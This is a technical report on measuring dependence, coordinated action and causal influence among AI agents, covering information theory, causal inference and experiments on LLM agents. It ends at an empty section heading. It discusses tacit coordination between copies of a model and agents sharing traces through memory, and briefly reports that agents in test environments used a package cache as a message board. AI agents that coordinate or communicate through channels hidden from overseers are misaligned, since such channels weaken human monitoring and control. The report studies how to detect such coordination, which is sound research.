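# Measuring how AI agents are related: statistical dependence, coordinated action and causal influence

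## Three ways the behaviour of AI agents can be related

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task over several steps. It takes an action, such as opening a file, calling a tool or sending a message, and uses the result to choose the next one. Most agents today run on a large language model, with surrounding software that supplies tools and memory. Organisations have begun to use agents in groups. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that processes new hires and has to work with other agents that open computer accounts and set up the payroll.

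Agents in such a group can behave alike, or act in ways that fit together, for quite different reasons. Reid and colleagues distinguish two failures that are hard to tell apart from the outside. In monoculture collapse, agents on similar models have the same weakness and so go wrong on the same inputs. In conformity bias, agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. If five agents all approve a forged invoice, either failure could be the cause. The difference matters because hiding the agents' answers from one another would help against conformity bias but not against a weakness they already shared.

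Three terms distinguish such cases. Two agents show *statistical dependence* if knowing what one did changes the probability of what the other did. One agent has *causal influence* on another if intervening to change what it does or says, with all else left alone, would change what the other does. *Coordinated action* means actions that fit together to produce a joint result because the agents adjusted them to one another, or to a shared plan, rule or signal. To establish coordination, an investigator has to know what the actions achieve together and why they fit.

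### From a log to a table

Comparing agents starts with a log of their actions. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Tampere University in which the log recorded, for every step, the time, the agent, the operation it chose (list the stored entries, read one, write one, submit an answer) and the result it got back. To compare two agents, X and Y, a researcher picks one choice that both of them make, codes it as 1 or 0 (approve or reject, say), and collects many episodes. The shares of episodes in which both chose 1, both chose 0, only X chose 1, or only Y chose 1 estimate the joint probability table. A single episode adds one count to one cell, so it provides no evidence of dependence.

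X and Y are independent when every cell equals the product of its row total and its column total, so that p(x, y) = p(x)p(y). Any departure is statistical dependence. A common measure of its size is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one choice reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Agreement alone is a poor measure of statistical dependence. Suppose X and Y each approve nine requests in ten, at random, without reading them. They agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of episodes, even though the mutual information between their decisions is zero.

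### Two systems with the same table

Now take two systems in which agents also agree 82% of the time, but each agent chooses 1 and 0 equally often.

In system A, a hidden fair coin lands on 0 or 1 before every episode. X and Y each copy the coin with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. When the coin shows 1, both choose 1 with probability 0.81. When it shows 0, both choose 1 only if both miscopy it, which has probability 0.01. Averaged over the two outcomes, both choose 1 with probability 0.41, and by symmetry both choose 0 with the same probability.

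In system B there is no coin. X chooses 1 or 0 with equal probability, and Y sees the choice and copies it with probability 0.82. Both choose 1 in 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 of episodes. The two systems have exactly the same table:

| | Y chooses 1 | Y chooses 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X chooses 1 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| X chooses 0 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Any measure that depends only on the table is also the same for both systems. For two evenly balanced choices, the correlation is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. The mutual information is 0.82 × log₂(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 × log₂(0.09/0.25), or about 0.32 bits. A million more episodes would make these estimates more precise but would not help distinguish the two systems.

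An experimenter can tell systems A and B apart by setting X's choice instead of only observing it. If X is made to choose 1 in system A, the coin is unaffected, so Y still chooses 1 half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). In system B, Y chooses 1 with probability 0.82 when X is made to choose 1, and with probability 0.18 when X is made to choose 0.

| | System A: both copy a coin | System B: Y copies X |
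|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Correlation | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mutual information | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Y chooses 1 when X happens to choose 1 | 82% | 82% |
| Y chooses 1 when an experimenter makes X choose 1 | 50% | 82% |
| Y chooses 1 when an experimenter makes X choose 0 | 50% | 18% |

This kind of interference is an intervention, and intervening on one agent tests for influence in only one direction. An experimenter who set only Y's choice in system B would see X stay at 50% and might wrongly conclude that neither agent affects the other. Measures that use the order of events, such as transfer entropy (the extra information that one agent's past gives about another's next action), provide information that the table alone does not, but they also rely only on observation.

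Researchers can intervene on software agents cheaply, whereas interventions on people are expensive and often unethical. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that a researcher can change a prompt, rerun an interaction and approximate what would have happened otherwise. Researchers who study agents therefore have less excuse than most social scientists for basing claims about influence on correlation.

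Neither the table nor the intervention shows whether the agents in system A are coordinating, because the probabilities would be the same either way. The coin might be a signal that both agents use to choose between two servers, so that their work ends up in the same place. Or it might be a feature of a document that both happen to notice, where it doesn't matter whether they match.

### Cases in which one relation holds without the others

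Two copies of a language model, in separate sessions, get the same exam question and give the same wrong answer. If this happens more often than their individual error rates would produce by chance, their errors are statistically dependent, as the errors of language models often are. Neither copy influenced the other, since they had no contact, and they had no joint result to coordinate on.

Agents on a fixed timetable, by contrast, can coordinate without statistical dependence or causal influence. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, a 1994 survey by Malone and Crowston, describes three workers in a job shop who need the same machine and could each be assigned time slots in advance. Two agents could share a test server in the same way, with X using it in the even hours and Y in the odd ones. This is coordinated action, because they avoid collisions by keeping to a plan made to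 prevent them. If X were made to skip its slot, Y would still use the server at its own hour, so X has no influence on Y. If the timetable never changes, there is no statistical dependence either, because Y's hour is already certain and knowing X's hour adds no information. Mutual information would then be zero even though the pair coordinates perfectly, and it would rise only if the timetable varied from day to day.

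One agent can influence another without coordinating with it, as in plain imitation. For example, an agent might find another agent's code and copy its odd way of naming files. This is influence because the copy would have been different if the original had been. It isn't coordination, because the two pieces of code serve different projects and produce nothing together. Ferrarotti and colleagues draw on the psychology of learning to make a related distinction. Imitation can be one-way and at a distance, as when somebody learns from a video, while interactive learning requires every participant to be a source and a receiver at the same time.

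One agent can also influence another without any dependence appearing in the pairwise table. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which two agents each pick one of two actions, and the payoffs are redrawn every round. One agent always announces truthfully what it will do. The other picks its best reply, which may be either action depending on that round's payoffs. Averaged over rounds, the announcement and the reply are independent, so their mutual information is zero when the payoffs are ignored. Yet in any given round, a different announcement could have changed the reply.

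Lowe and colleagues found the opposite problem when they trained agents to play simple games with a message channel. Some agents sent messages that were informative about their own next action but had no effect on the other player. In the paper's terms, a sender shows positive signalling when its message is statistically dependent on what it sees or does, and a receiver shows positive listening when it behaves differently with the message than without it. They measure listening by changing the message and seeing how far the receiver's action probabilities move. This is causal influence as defined above, with a message in place of an action.

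*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) opens with a harder case, a puzzle in which two agents who cannot communicate each choose a number between 1 and 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. People often solve such puzzles by choosing an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Suppose two copies of one model both choose 50. If the model chooses 50 whenever it is asked for a number, the match is a by-product of shared habits. If it normally chooses 37 but switches to 50 because a partner has to match it, each copy has adjusted its choice to the partner it expects, and the two are coordinating without influencing each other. Asking the model for a number once with a partner and once without would help distinguish the two explanations.

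Shared habits can help copies do very well in a game like this. In an example from *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), when two agents independently pick the same option, one gets 3 and the other 2, while players who randomise as the game's mixed equilibrium prescribes would average 1.2 each. But the same tendency to match would hurt agents in games that reward them for taking different roles. A high degree of dependence alone therefore doesn't show that a group works well together.

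### Reichenbach's principle and the layers of common cause

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic account of what can be inferred from a correlation, in a book published in 1956, after his death. *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, then either one causes the other or some earlier event causes both. In the second case, the earlier event, C, must make each of the two events more likely, and the two must be independent of each other both given that C happened and given that it did not. Philosophers say that such a C "screens off" the events from each other.

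The coin in system A meets all four. Each agent chooses 1 with probability 0.9 when the coin shows 1 and 0.1 when it does not. In episodes where the coin shows 1, both agents choose 1 with probability 0.81, which is exactly 0.9 × 0.9, so the correlation of 0.64 disappears once the coin is known.

Reichenbach's example was a theatre troupe whose two leads tend to fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. With the encyclopedia's numbers, the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each lead falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on others. Each lead is then ill 17% of the time and both are ill together 7.3% of the time, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. When both are ill, there is about an 88% chance that the food was tainted and a 12% chance that the illnesses are unrelated. Similarly, a correlation across many runs of AI agents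 is evidence that a common cause exists, but it does not establish that this cause was at work in the one run that somebody is investigating.

The principle has exceptions, or at least disputed cases. The best known is pairs of entangled particles in quantum physics. Another is events that are not fully distinct. Typing "Lew" is correlated with typing "Lewis" because it is part of typing "Lewis", not because it causes it. The same problem can arise in agent logs, for instance if a system records one tool call under both the agent that made it and its supervisor. A researcher who mistakes the two records for actions by two agents will find a perfect correlation that comes only from the double recording.

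For AI agents, C could be several things. The most basic is the model's weights, the numbers that are fixed by training and shared by every copy of the model. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which one player sees either a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can switch on a light, which loses no points but has no agreed meaning, or remove a wall to show the animal, which loses 5 points. A right guess earns both players 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently took "light on" to mean "cat", so it did well with a copy of itself and badly with other models. In one failed episode, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took the light to mean "dog" and wrote in its reasoning that this was the natural convention.

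However, identical weights do not guarantee a useful match. When Hayler and colleagues told the agents that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the other cases it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner could not use the light to work out which animal was there.

Training data is a separate layer, because models with different weights may have learned from much of the same text. Ferrarotti and colleagues describe the usual order as training on web-scale text, then on curated examples, then on human preferences, followed by adaptation to the context during use. Two companies' models can develop the same behaviour at any of the training stages without sharing any weights.

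Agents can also behave alike because they were given the same instructions. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short warning against arbitrary conventions and put it in the agents' prompts. Different models then consistently removed the wall and took the safe reward of 5, although they exchanged no information.

The task's wording has a similar effect on agents. When the researchers renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", or translated the whole game into German, several models changed their play even though every payoff stayed the same. Agents that receive the same document or phrasing can therefore shift together. Finally, a shared environment can make agents act alike. If a website goes down, a thousand agents may retry within the same minute without any contact among them.

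These layers act at the same time, so they are hard to rule out. According to the encyclopedia, if two events have two common causes, holding one fixed leaves the correlation that comes from the other. For example, giving two agents different prompts does not remove what their weights have in common. A researcher also can't expect a coarse version of a cause to screen off the correlation. If the common cause is a particular set of weights or batch of training data, controlling for the vendor's name will leave some correlation unexplained, which the researcher could easily mistake for influence.

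### What counts as coordination

Reichenbach's principle explains a correlation by a common cause or by causal influence, and coordination falls under these two explanations. When agents follow a common plan, the plan is the common cause, and when they adjust to each other, they do so through influence. Whether either case counts as coordination depends on how the result comes about, which the literature defines in at least three ways.

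The most permissive notion comes from the study of insects. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé noticed that termites repairing a nest drop mud more or less at random, that each deposit prompts other termites to add mud in the same spot, and that the heaps grow into columns and arches. He called this stigmergy, and it explained how insects build together without a plan or direct contact, as Heylighen (2016) recounts in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II* (Heylighen, 2016) gives the general form, in which an action leaves a trace in some medium and the trace stimulates a further action, as with edits to a Wikipedia page. AI agents can use a shared file or a cache as the medium. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments used a package cache as a message board.

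Malone and Crowston define coordination more strictly, as "managing dependencies between activities", and add that without interdependence there is nothing to coordinate. They use "dependency" to mean that one activity needs something from another or gets in its way, which is different from statistical dependence. For example, two jobs may need the same machine, one may have to finish before the next can start, or both may have to happen at the same moment. Coordination is any way of managing these dependencies, from first come, first served to a manager's decision.

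One run of the Tampere experiment shows how much these definitions differ. Four agents shared a store that the prompt described as each agent's own workspace. Two of them had to report the product of two numbers, but one could work out only the first, 39, and the other only the second, 34. Each wrote its number to the store, found the other's, and submitted 1326. The other two agents had unrelated exercises, each asking for the eighth term of a sequence, and both saved their answers as "eighth_term". The later entry, 77, replaced the earlier one, 52. The agent that had computed 52 then read 77, noted that it was incorrect, and submitted 52.

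Abrahamsson and colleagues count both pairs' reads as coordination in Heylighen's minimal sense, because in each case an agent acted on a trace that another had left. Only the pair that split a calculation had a dependency to manage. The other two agents picked the same name because their tasks used the same words, which is a common cause in the input. One of them read an entry, but it did not change that agent's answer.

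The most demanding definition requires a shared intention. The philosopher John Searle imagined people scattered about a park who all run to a shelter when it starts to rain, and then the same people making the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* uses the case to introduce the problem that only the dancers are acting together, although the movements are the same in both cases. Searle proposed that the dancers differ because each has an intention of the form "we are doing this".

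*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) explains shared intention in terms of ordinary individual intentions. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston if each intends that they go together, partly through the other's intention; each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to one another along the way; each will keep the intention as long as the other does; and all of this is largely out in the open between them. Strangers who avoid bumping into each other on a crowded pavement respond to one another in complicated ways but don't meet these conditions. Bratman presents the conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether shared intention could arise in other ways, so failing to meet them does not show that agents lack a shared intention.

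This report uses a definition of coordinated action close to Malone and Crowston's. It requires a joint result, and parts that fit together because the agents adjusted them to each other or to something they share. The agents on a timetable meet this definition, as do termites, whether or not they have intentions, but the agent that read 77 and kept its own answer does not. The choice is partly practical, because an investigator can check whether a result depended on how the parts fit, and can change the plan or the partner to see whether the parts change too. Shared intention is a further claim that needs its own evidence because, as Searle's park example shows, the same log of actions is compatible with agents having a shared intention or lacking one.

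The Tampere data illustrate such evidence and how easily it falls short. With one model, OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, the agents that held half a calculation wrote their result to the store in all 50 runs where others could read it and in all 50 where nobody could. Abrahamsson and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the agents wrote in order to be read. It is weaker than it looks, because the prompts were identical and an agent could not tell which kind of store it had. An agent that wrote in order to be read would therefore have written just as often with either store.

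The agents' recorded reasoning is more direct evidence on this question. Of the 381 agents that had half a calculation and read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another worker, process or person, and 20 of those did so before they had seen any entry but their own. Most of the 381 seem to have been looking up a value that the task had named. A proper test of intention would vary what the writer knows about its possible readers, and Abrahamsson and colleagues did not run that experiment.

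## Theory: what observed behaviour can and cannot reveal

A single table is enough to compare two agents that make one choice each. Real logs cover many agents over many steps, and information theory has measures for these too. All of them build on entropy, the uncertainty of a variable in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an action that never varies has an entropy of zero.

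### Measures of dependence

In terms of entropy, the mutual information defined in the previous section is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for somebody who knows X. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for an observer who already knows a further variable, Z:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)}$$

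For the two agents that copied a hidden coin, conditioning on the coin brings the 0.32 bits down to zero.

Conditioning on Z can create dependence as well as remove it, so it does not simply subtract Z's contribution, as James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) stress in *Information Flows?*. Suppose X and Z are independent fair bits and Y is their exclusive-or (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). X and Y are then independent, but anyone who knows Z can work out Y from X, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit.

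For a group of n agents, total correlation compares their separate uncertainties, added up, with the uncertainty of the group as a whole:

$$TC(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

Three agents that copy one fair coin have a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits. If two agents act at random and a third acts on the exclusive-or of their bits, the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Every pair is still independent, so an investigator who compared only pairs would find no dependence. Because total correlation is one number for the whole group, it does not show how the dependence is distributed among the members, as Williams and Beer (2010) point out in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*.

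Transfer entropy brings in time:

$$T_{X\to Y} = I(Y_t\,;\,X_{<t}\mid Y_{<t})$$

Here Y_t is Y's action at step t, and X_{<t} and Y_{<t} are X's and Y's actions before that step. Transfer entropy measures how much better Y's next action can be predicted from both agents' pasts than from Y's past alone. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) adapts it to conversations by comparing a language model's predictions of one speaker's words with and without access to what the other speaker said. Transfer entropy does not measure influence, though it is easy to mistake for such a measure because it has a direction.

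### Forcing an action

Measures of influence use the probabilities that hold when an experimenter sets an action. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting X to the value x is do(X = x). For two-valued actions, the simplest such measure is the average causal effect:

$$ACE(X\to Y) = P(Y{=}1\mid do(X{=}1)) - P(Y{=}1\mid do(X{=}0))$$

In the previous section's two systems, the average causal effect is 0 when both agents copy a coin and 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 when Y copies X.

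Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, express influence in bits instead. Their information flow from X to Y is

$$I(X\to Y) = \sum_{x} p(x)\sum_{y} p(y\mid do(x))\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y\mid do(x'))}$$

To measure the flow, an experimenter chooses X's action at random, with each action as frequent as it normally is, and computes the mutual information between the chosen action and Y's response. The flow is 0 bits when both agents copy the coin and 0.32 bits when Y copies X. In a second version, I(X → Y | do(S)), the experimenter also holds a set S of other agents fixed to isolate X's influence on Y that does not pass through them.

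Holding other agents fixed can raise the flow as well as lower it. In an example like one of Ay and Polani's, two agents each copy a bit from a document, and a third raises an alarm if the copies differ. The copies always match, so changing the document has no effect on the alarm. But if an experimenter fixes one copy, the alarm depends entirely on the document, and the flow from document to alarm rises from 0 to 1 bit.

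An intervention also disturbs the system. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises the objection that a flow measured under intervention may not describe the undisturbed system. This is a practical concern with language models, because an agent that receives a message the supposed sender would never have sent may question it instead of acting on it.

### A delayed feed and a hidden bit

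Suppose two agents, X and Y, read the same feed, which delivers a new random bit at every step. X acts on each bit as it arrives and Y acts on it one step later, so Y's action always equals X's previous one. Y's own past doesn't help predict its next action, because each bit is new, but X's last action predicts it perfectly. The transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit from X to Y, the maximum for a two-valued action, and zero from Y to X. The log would look the same if Y copied X's previous action. But if an experimenter forced X to choose 1, Y would still act on the bit from the feed, so the average causal effect of X on Y and the information flow from X to Y are both zero.

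The problem remains in the more realistic case where the agents make errors. If each agent misreads one bit in ten, Y's action matches X's previous one 82% of the time, and the transfer entropy is 0.32 bits. Also conditioning on the feed's past would reduce it to zero. James and colleagues discuss such a measure, causation entropy, which is transfer entropy conditioned on the past of a third process. But the analyst needs a log of the feed to use it.

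Transfer entropy can also be zero when influence is strong. Ay and Polani compare two systems in which agents X and Y start on opposite bits and both switch at every step. In the first system, each agent copies the other's last action, while in the second, each reverses its own last action and ignores the other. The logs are identical, and transfer entropy is zero in both because each agent's past already determines its next action. If the experimenter holds the receiver's own past fixed, the information flow between the agents is 1 bit in the first system and 0 in the second.

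Even an experiment can miss a causal effect if a hidden variable changes the effect's direction from run to run. Suppose X and Y each vote yes or no, and Y's vote is the exclusive-or of X's vote and a fair bit, H, which is drawn anew in each run and never recorded. Y votes the same way as X when H is 0 and the opposite way when H is 1, so in every run Y would have voted differently if X had. But if X votes yes half the time, each cell of the joint table is 0.25 and the mutual information is zero. Y also votes yes half the time whichever way an experimenter makes X vote, so the average causal effect and the information flow with nothing else held fixed are both zero.

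No experiment that records only one X and one Y per run can distinguish this agent from one that ignores X and flips its own coin. To find the influence, an experimenter has to know H or hold it fixed. If H is logged, the experimenter can separate the runs where H is 0, in which X's vote has an effect of +1, from those where H is 1, in which the effect is −1. These effects cancel in the average. If H is not logged, the experimenter could use a counterfactual replay, which repeats the episode with the same H but a different vote by X. In a language model, H might be the random numbers that the software uses to pick each word, so a replay that drew new ones could miss this kind of influence. The game that Lowe and colleagues describe is similar, and its changing payoffs play the role of H.

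| System | Mutual information between X's last action and Y's next | Transfer entropy from X to Y | Average effect of forcing X | Does X affect Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both read one feed, Y a step later | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | No |
| Each copies the other's last action | 1 bit | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Each reverses its own last action | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | No |
| Y combines X's last action with a hidden fair bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, in every run |

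Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, propose a measure that handles the exclusive-or correctly. They treat the link from X to Y as a wire. An experimenter cuts it and feeds the loose end with random values that have X's usual frequencies but no connection to anything else. The strength of the link is the distance between the distribution before the cut and the one after it:

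$$C_{X\to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y\mid x',z)}$$

Here z stands for Y's other direct causes. If z is the hidden bit, the exclusive-or link has a strength of 1 bit.

The measure also detects influence that conditional mutual information misses. Suppose Y reads a document and X's summary of it, and the summary always repeats the document's verdict. Given the document, the summary adds nothing to a prediction of what Y will do, so the conditional mutual information is zero even if Y relies on the summary alone. Removing X's influence on Y would mean giving Y summaries of other documents, and Y's behaviour would then change. With AI agents, an experimenter can do this by shuffling messages between episodes, but an analyst who has only the log cannot estimate the effect, because the log contains no case in which document and summary disagree. Janzing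 and colleagues also assume that no unrecorded cause acts on several of the variables, an assumption that is often in doubt.

### Synergy, redundancy and a dispute

In the exclusive-or case, X's action and the hidden bit separately give no information about Y's action, but together they determine it. Information that sources provide only in combination is called synergy, and information that each source provides without the other is called redundancy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two letters. The reader needs both letters if one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it (synergy), but only one if both contain the same plain text (redundancy).

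Williams and Beer proposed dividing the information that two sources give about a target into four parts: redundancy R, unique information U₁ and U₂ from each source, and synergy S. Their partial information decomposition has to satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} I(X_1,X_2;Y) &= R+U_1+U_2+S\\ I(X_1;Y) &= R+U_1\\ I(X_2;Y) &= R+U_2 \end{aligned}$$

For the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, the left-hand sides are 1, 0 and 0 bits. If no part can be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ must all be zero, so the whole bit is synergy.

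James and colleagues use the decomposition to split transfer entropy from X to Y into the unique information from X's past and the synergy between X's past and Y's past. If Y's next action is the exclusive-or of X's last action and Y's last action, transfer entropy from X is 1 bit, although X's past alone does not help predict Y. They argue that only the unique part should count as a flow from X.

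Synergy does not require any contact between the sources. If two agents in separate rooms pick bits at random and a program opens a gate when the bits differ, the program's rule creates 1 bit of synergy between the agents about whether the gate opens. Synergy in a group of agents therefore depends on which target the researcher chooses, and does not by itself show that the agents interacted.

There are only three equations for the four unknowns, so one of the unknowns has to be defined separately. Most researchers define the redundancy, R. Williams and Beer calculate how much information each source gives about each outcome of Y, take the smaller amount for each outcome, and average over outcomes. A simpler rule, minimum mutual information, sets R to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y).

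The main dispute is over the case where X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and Y records both. Each source gives 1 bit about Y, so both rules give 1 bit of redundancy. The equations then give no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Critics object that two independent bits have nothing in common, so each should count as 1 bit of unique information, with no redundancy and no synergy. Liardi and colleagues report one reply, that this intuition depends on labels. If the four possible records were called A, B, C and D, the probabilities would not show that the record has one part for each source, and information measures normally don't depend on what outcomes are called.

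This dispute affects claims about AI agents. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. One of their tests takes two agents' present states as the sources and their joint future state as the target. Suppose the agents have no contact and each repeats its own last bit for ever. The target is then two independent bits, and the test still gives 1 bit of synergy under minimum mutual information. Riedl's group experiments used minimum mutual information, and their robustness checks included a baseline that allows for repetition.

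Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that minimum mutual information may not suit every setting, and describe it as an upper bound on redundancy. But rearranging the equations gives

$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + R$$

so overestimating redundancy overestimates synergy by the same amount. A safer test leaves R out. If the information from both sources together exceeds the sum of what they give separately, synergy is positive under every definition that keeps redundancy at zero or above. The difference is 1 bit for the exclusive-or and zero for the two agents that repeat themselves. Riedl and Rosas have a second test on this principle, which they call the practical criterion. Its weakness is that a lot of redundancy can cancel out real synergy.

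Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus, partly for a mathematical reason. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no decomposition can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms, keep every part non-negative and also meet the critics' demand about copied bits. The proof's example adds a third source, X₃, that is the exclusive-or of the first two, and uses a target that records all three. Each of the three recorded bits is available from one source alone and also from the other two together, which makes 3 bits of redundant information. But the target contains only 2 bits of information in total, so the other parts must sum to −1 bit and at least one of them must be negative.

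Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that the parts of such a decomposition can't keep three properties of ordinary mutual information at once: being non-negative, being unaffected by relabelling, and obeying a chain rule. Under the chain rule, redundancy about two targets equals redundancy about one plus redundancy about the other given the first. Researchers therefore have to give up at least one of these properties, and a figure for synergy means little unless they also state the definition and the target.

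### Influence or similarity

Social scientists met similar problems when they asked whether people are influenced by those around them. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski showed that when people's behaviour depends partly on the average behaviour of their group, researchers generally cannot tell from data on behaviour how strong that dependence is. He called this the reflection problem, because a person and their mirror image also move together.

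The algebra is short. Take large teams of coding agents. Let yᵢ be the number of tests that agent i runs and zᵢ the number of warnings in its instructions, with ȳ and z̄ for the team averages, and suppose that

$$y_i = a + b\,\bar y + c\,\bar z + d\,z_i + \text{error}$$

Here b is the influence of teammates' behaviour, c is the effect of the warnings that teammates received (perhaps through shared files), and d is the effect of the agent's own warnings. Averaging over the team gives ȳ = (a + (c + d)z̄)/(1 − b). Putting this back into the equation gives

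$$y_i = \frac{a}{1-b} + \frac{c+bd}{1-b}\,\bar z + d\,z_i + \text{error}$$

A regression can estimate only three numbers, the intercept and two coefficients, which is not enough to determine the four unknowns a, b, c and d. For example, with a = 0 and d = 1, the data look the same whether b = 0.5 and c = 0 or b = 0 and c = 1. But making one agent run more tests would lead its teammates to run more only in the first case.

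Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that a record of who was in contact with whom, and when, is generally not enough to distinguish influence from homophily. Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to form ties. In their example, two friends, Ian and Joey, both jump off a bridge. Ian may have copied Joey, or they may have become friends because they both love roller-coasters, and the same taste for thrills made each of them jump.

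Joey's jump is evidence that Joey likes thrills and, because he and Ian are friends, that Ian does too. A taste for thrills makes Ian more likely to jump, so Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's later behaviour even if neither influences the other. If the taste is not recorded, adjusting for Ian's earlier behaviour or other known traits does not separate shared taste from influence, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear.

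Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler had suggested using one-sided friendships to distinguish influence from shared causes. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared cause such as a new fast-food restaurant would affect both. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people who had a hidden trait but did not influence one another. The estimates for the two directions still differed, and the difference was positive in about 77% of the networks, compared with the roughly 50% expected from a valid test.

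Similarity can also create ties between AI agents. A program that assigns work may put agents that run on the same model on the same project, and agents on a public platform may follow accounts whose posts resemble their own.

Influence can also look like the effect of a shared trait. In another of Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, people with the same trait were more likely to be connected. They began with random choices and then copied random neighbours. The trait had no effect on anyone's choice, but after enough copying it predicted the choices well, and in one run the direction of the association reversed during the simulation. Similarly, if agents from one vendor mostly exchanged messages with each other, copying alone could make it seem that the vendor's training had determined their choices.

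### What restores identification

Statisticians call an effect identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. The most direct way to identify influence is to log the common causes. Shalizi and Thomas show that in their model it is enough to record either everything that links the hidden traits to behaviour or everything that links those traits to the ties. They call this utopian for people, but it is more realistic for AI agents, because a developer can log the model version, the prompt and every input. However, logging is not enough if the common causes completely determine behaviour. For example, if one document determines what both agents do, the log contains no case in which X acted differently on the same document.

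A third agent can help test whether one agent influenced another. Shalizi and Thomas mention a study that used someone who was equally similar to the person in question but could not have influenced them. For AI agents, this might be an agent K with the same model, instructions and inputs as X but no channel to Y. If Y's actions depend more strongly on X's than on K's, the difference is evidence of influence.

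An instrument is something that changes X's behaviour, affects Y only through X, and is unrelated to any cause the two share. Suppose a tool that only X uses breaks down at random times. During breakdowns, the share of episodes in which X posts a warning falls from 70% to 20%, and the share in which Y stops work falls from 55% to 40%. Dividing the 15-point fall in stoppages by the 50-point fall in warnings gives 0.3, which estimates how much a warning from X raises the probability that Y stops. The estimate applies to the warnings that the breakdowns prevented, and assumes that breakdowns never cause extra ones. If the breakdowns also slow Y down directly, the estimate is wrong, and the error may not be detectable from the data.

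In a natural experiment, an outside event creates the groups to be compared. A company might switch on messaging for half its servers in March and the rest in April, for reasons unrelated to the agents' behaviour. An analyst can then compare how behaviour changed on the two sets of servers in March. The comparison assumes that both sets would have changed equally without messaging. This assumption would fail if the March servers also received a new model that month.

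Random assignment needs fewer assumptions. If a coin flip determines what X does, no common cause can affect X's action, and a difference in Y beyond what chance would produce must come from X. Assigning the ties at random removes homophily in the same way. But randomisation estimates average effects, so it would miss the exclusive-or influence described above. The results are also harder to interpret when treated agents affect the comparison group, which is called interference. Ferrarotti and colleagues cite interference as a reason why causal inference is harder in networks of agents. Experimenters can limit it by randomising whole groups that have no contact with one another.

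Without any of these, an analyst may still be able to set limits on the size of an effect. *Inferring latent structures via information inequalities* (2014) derives minimum values for causal strength from observed entropies. These limits depend on an assumed map of what can affect what, and may be wrong if the map is wrong.

### Coordination through a shared signal

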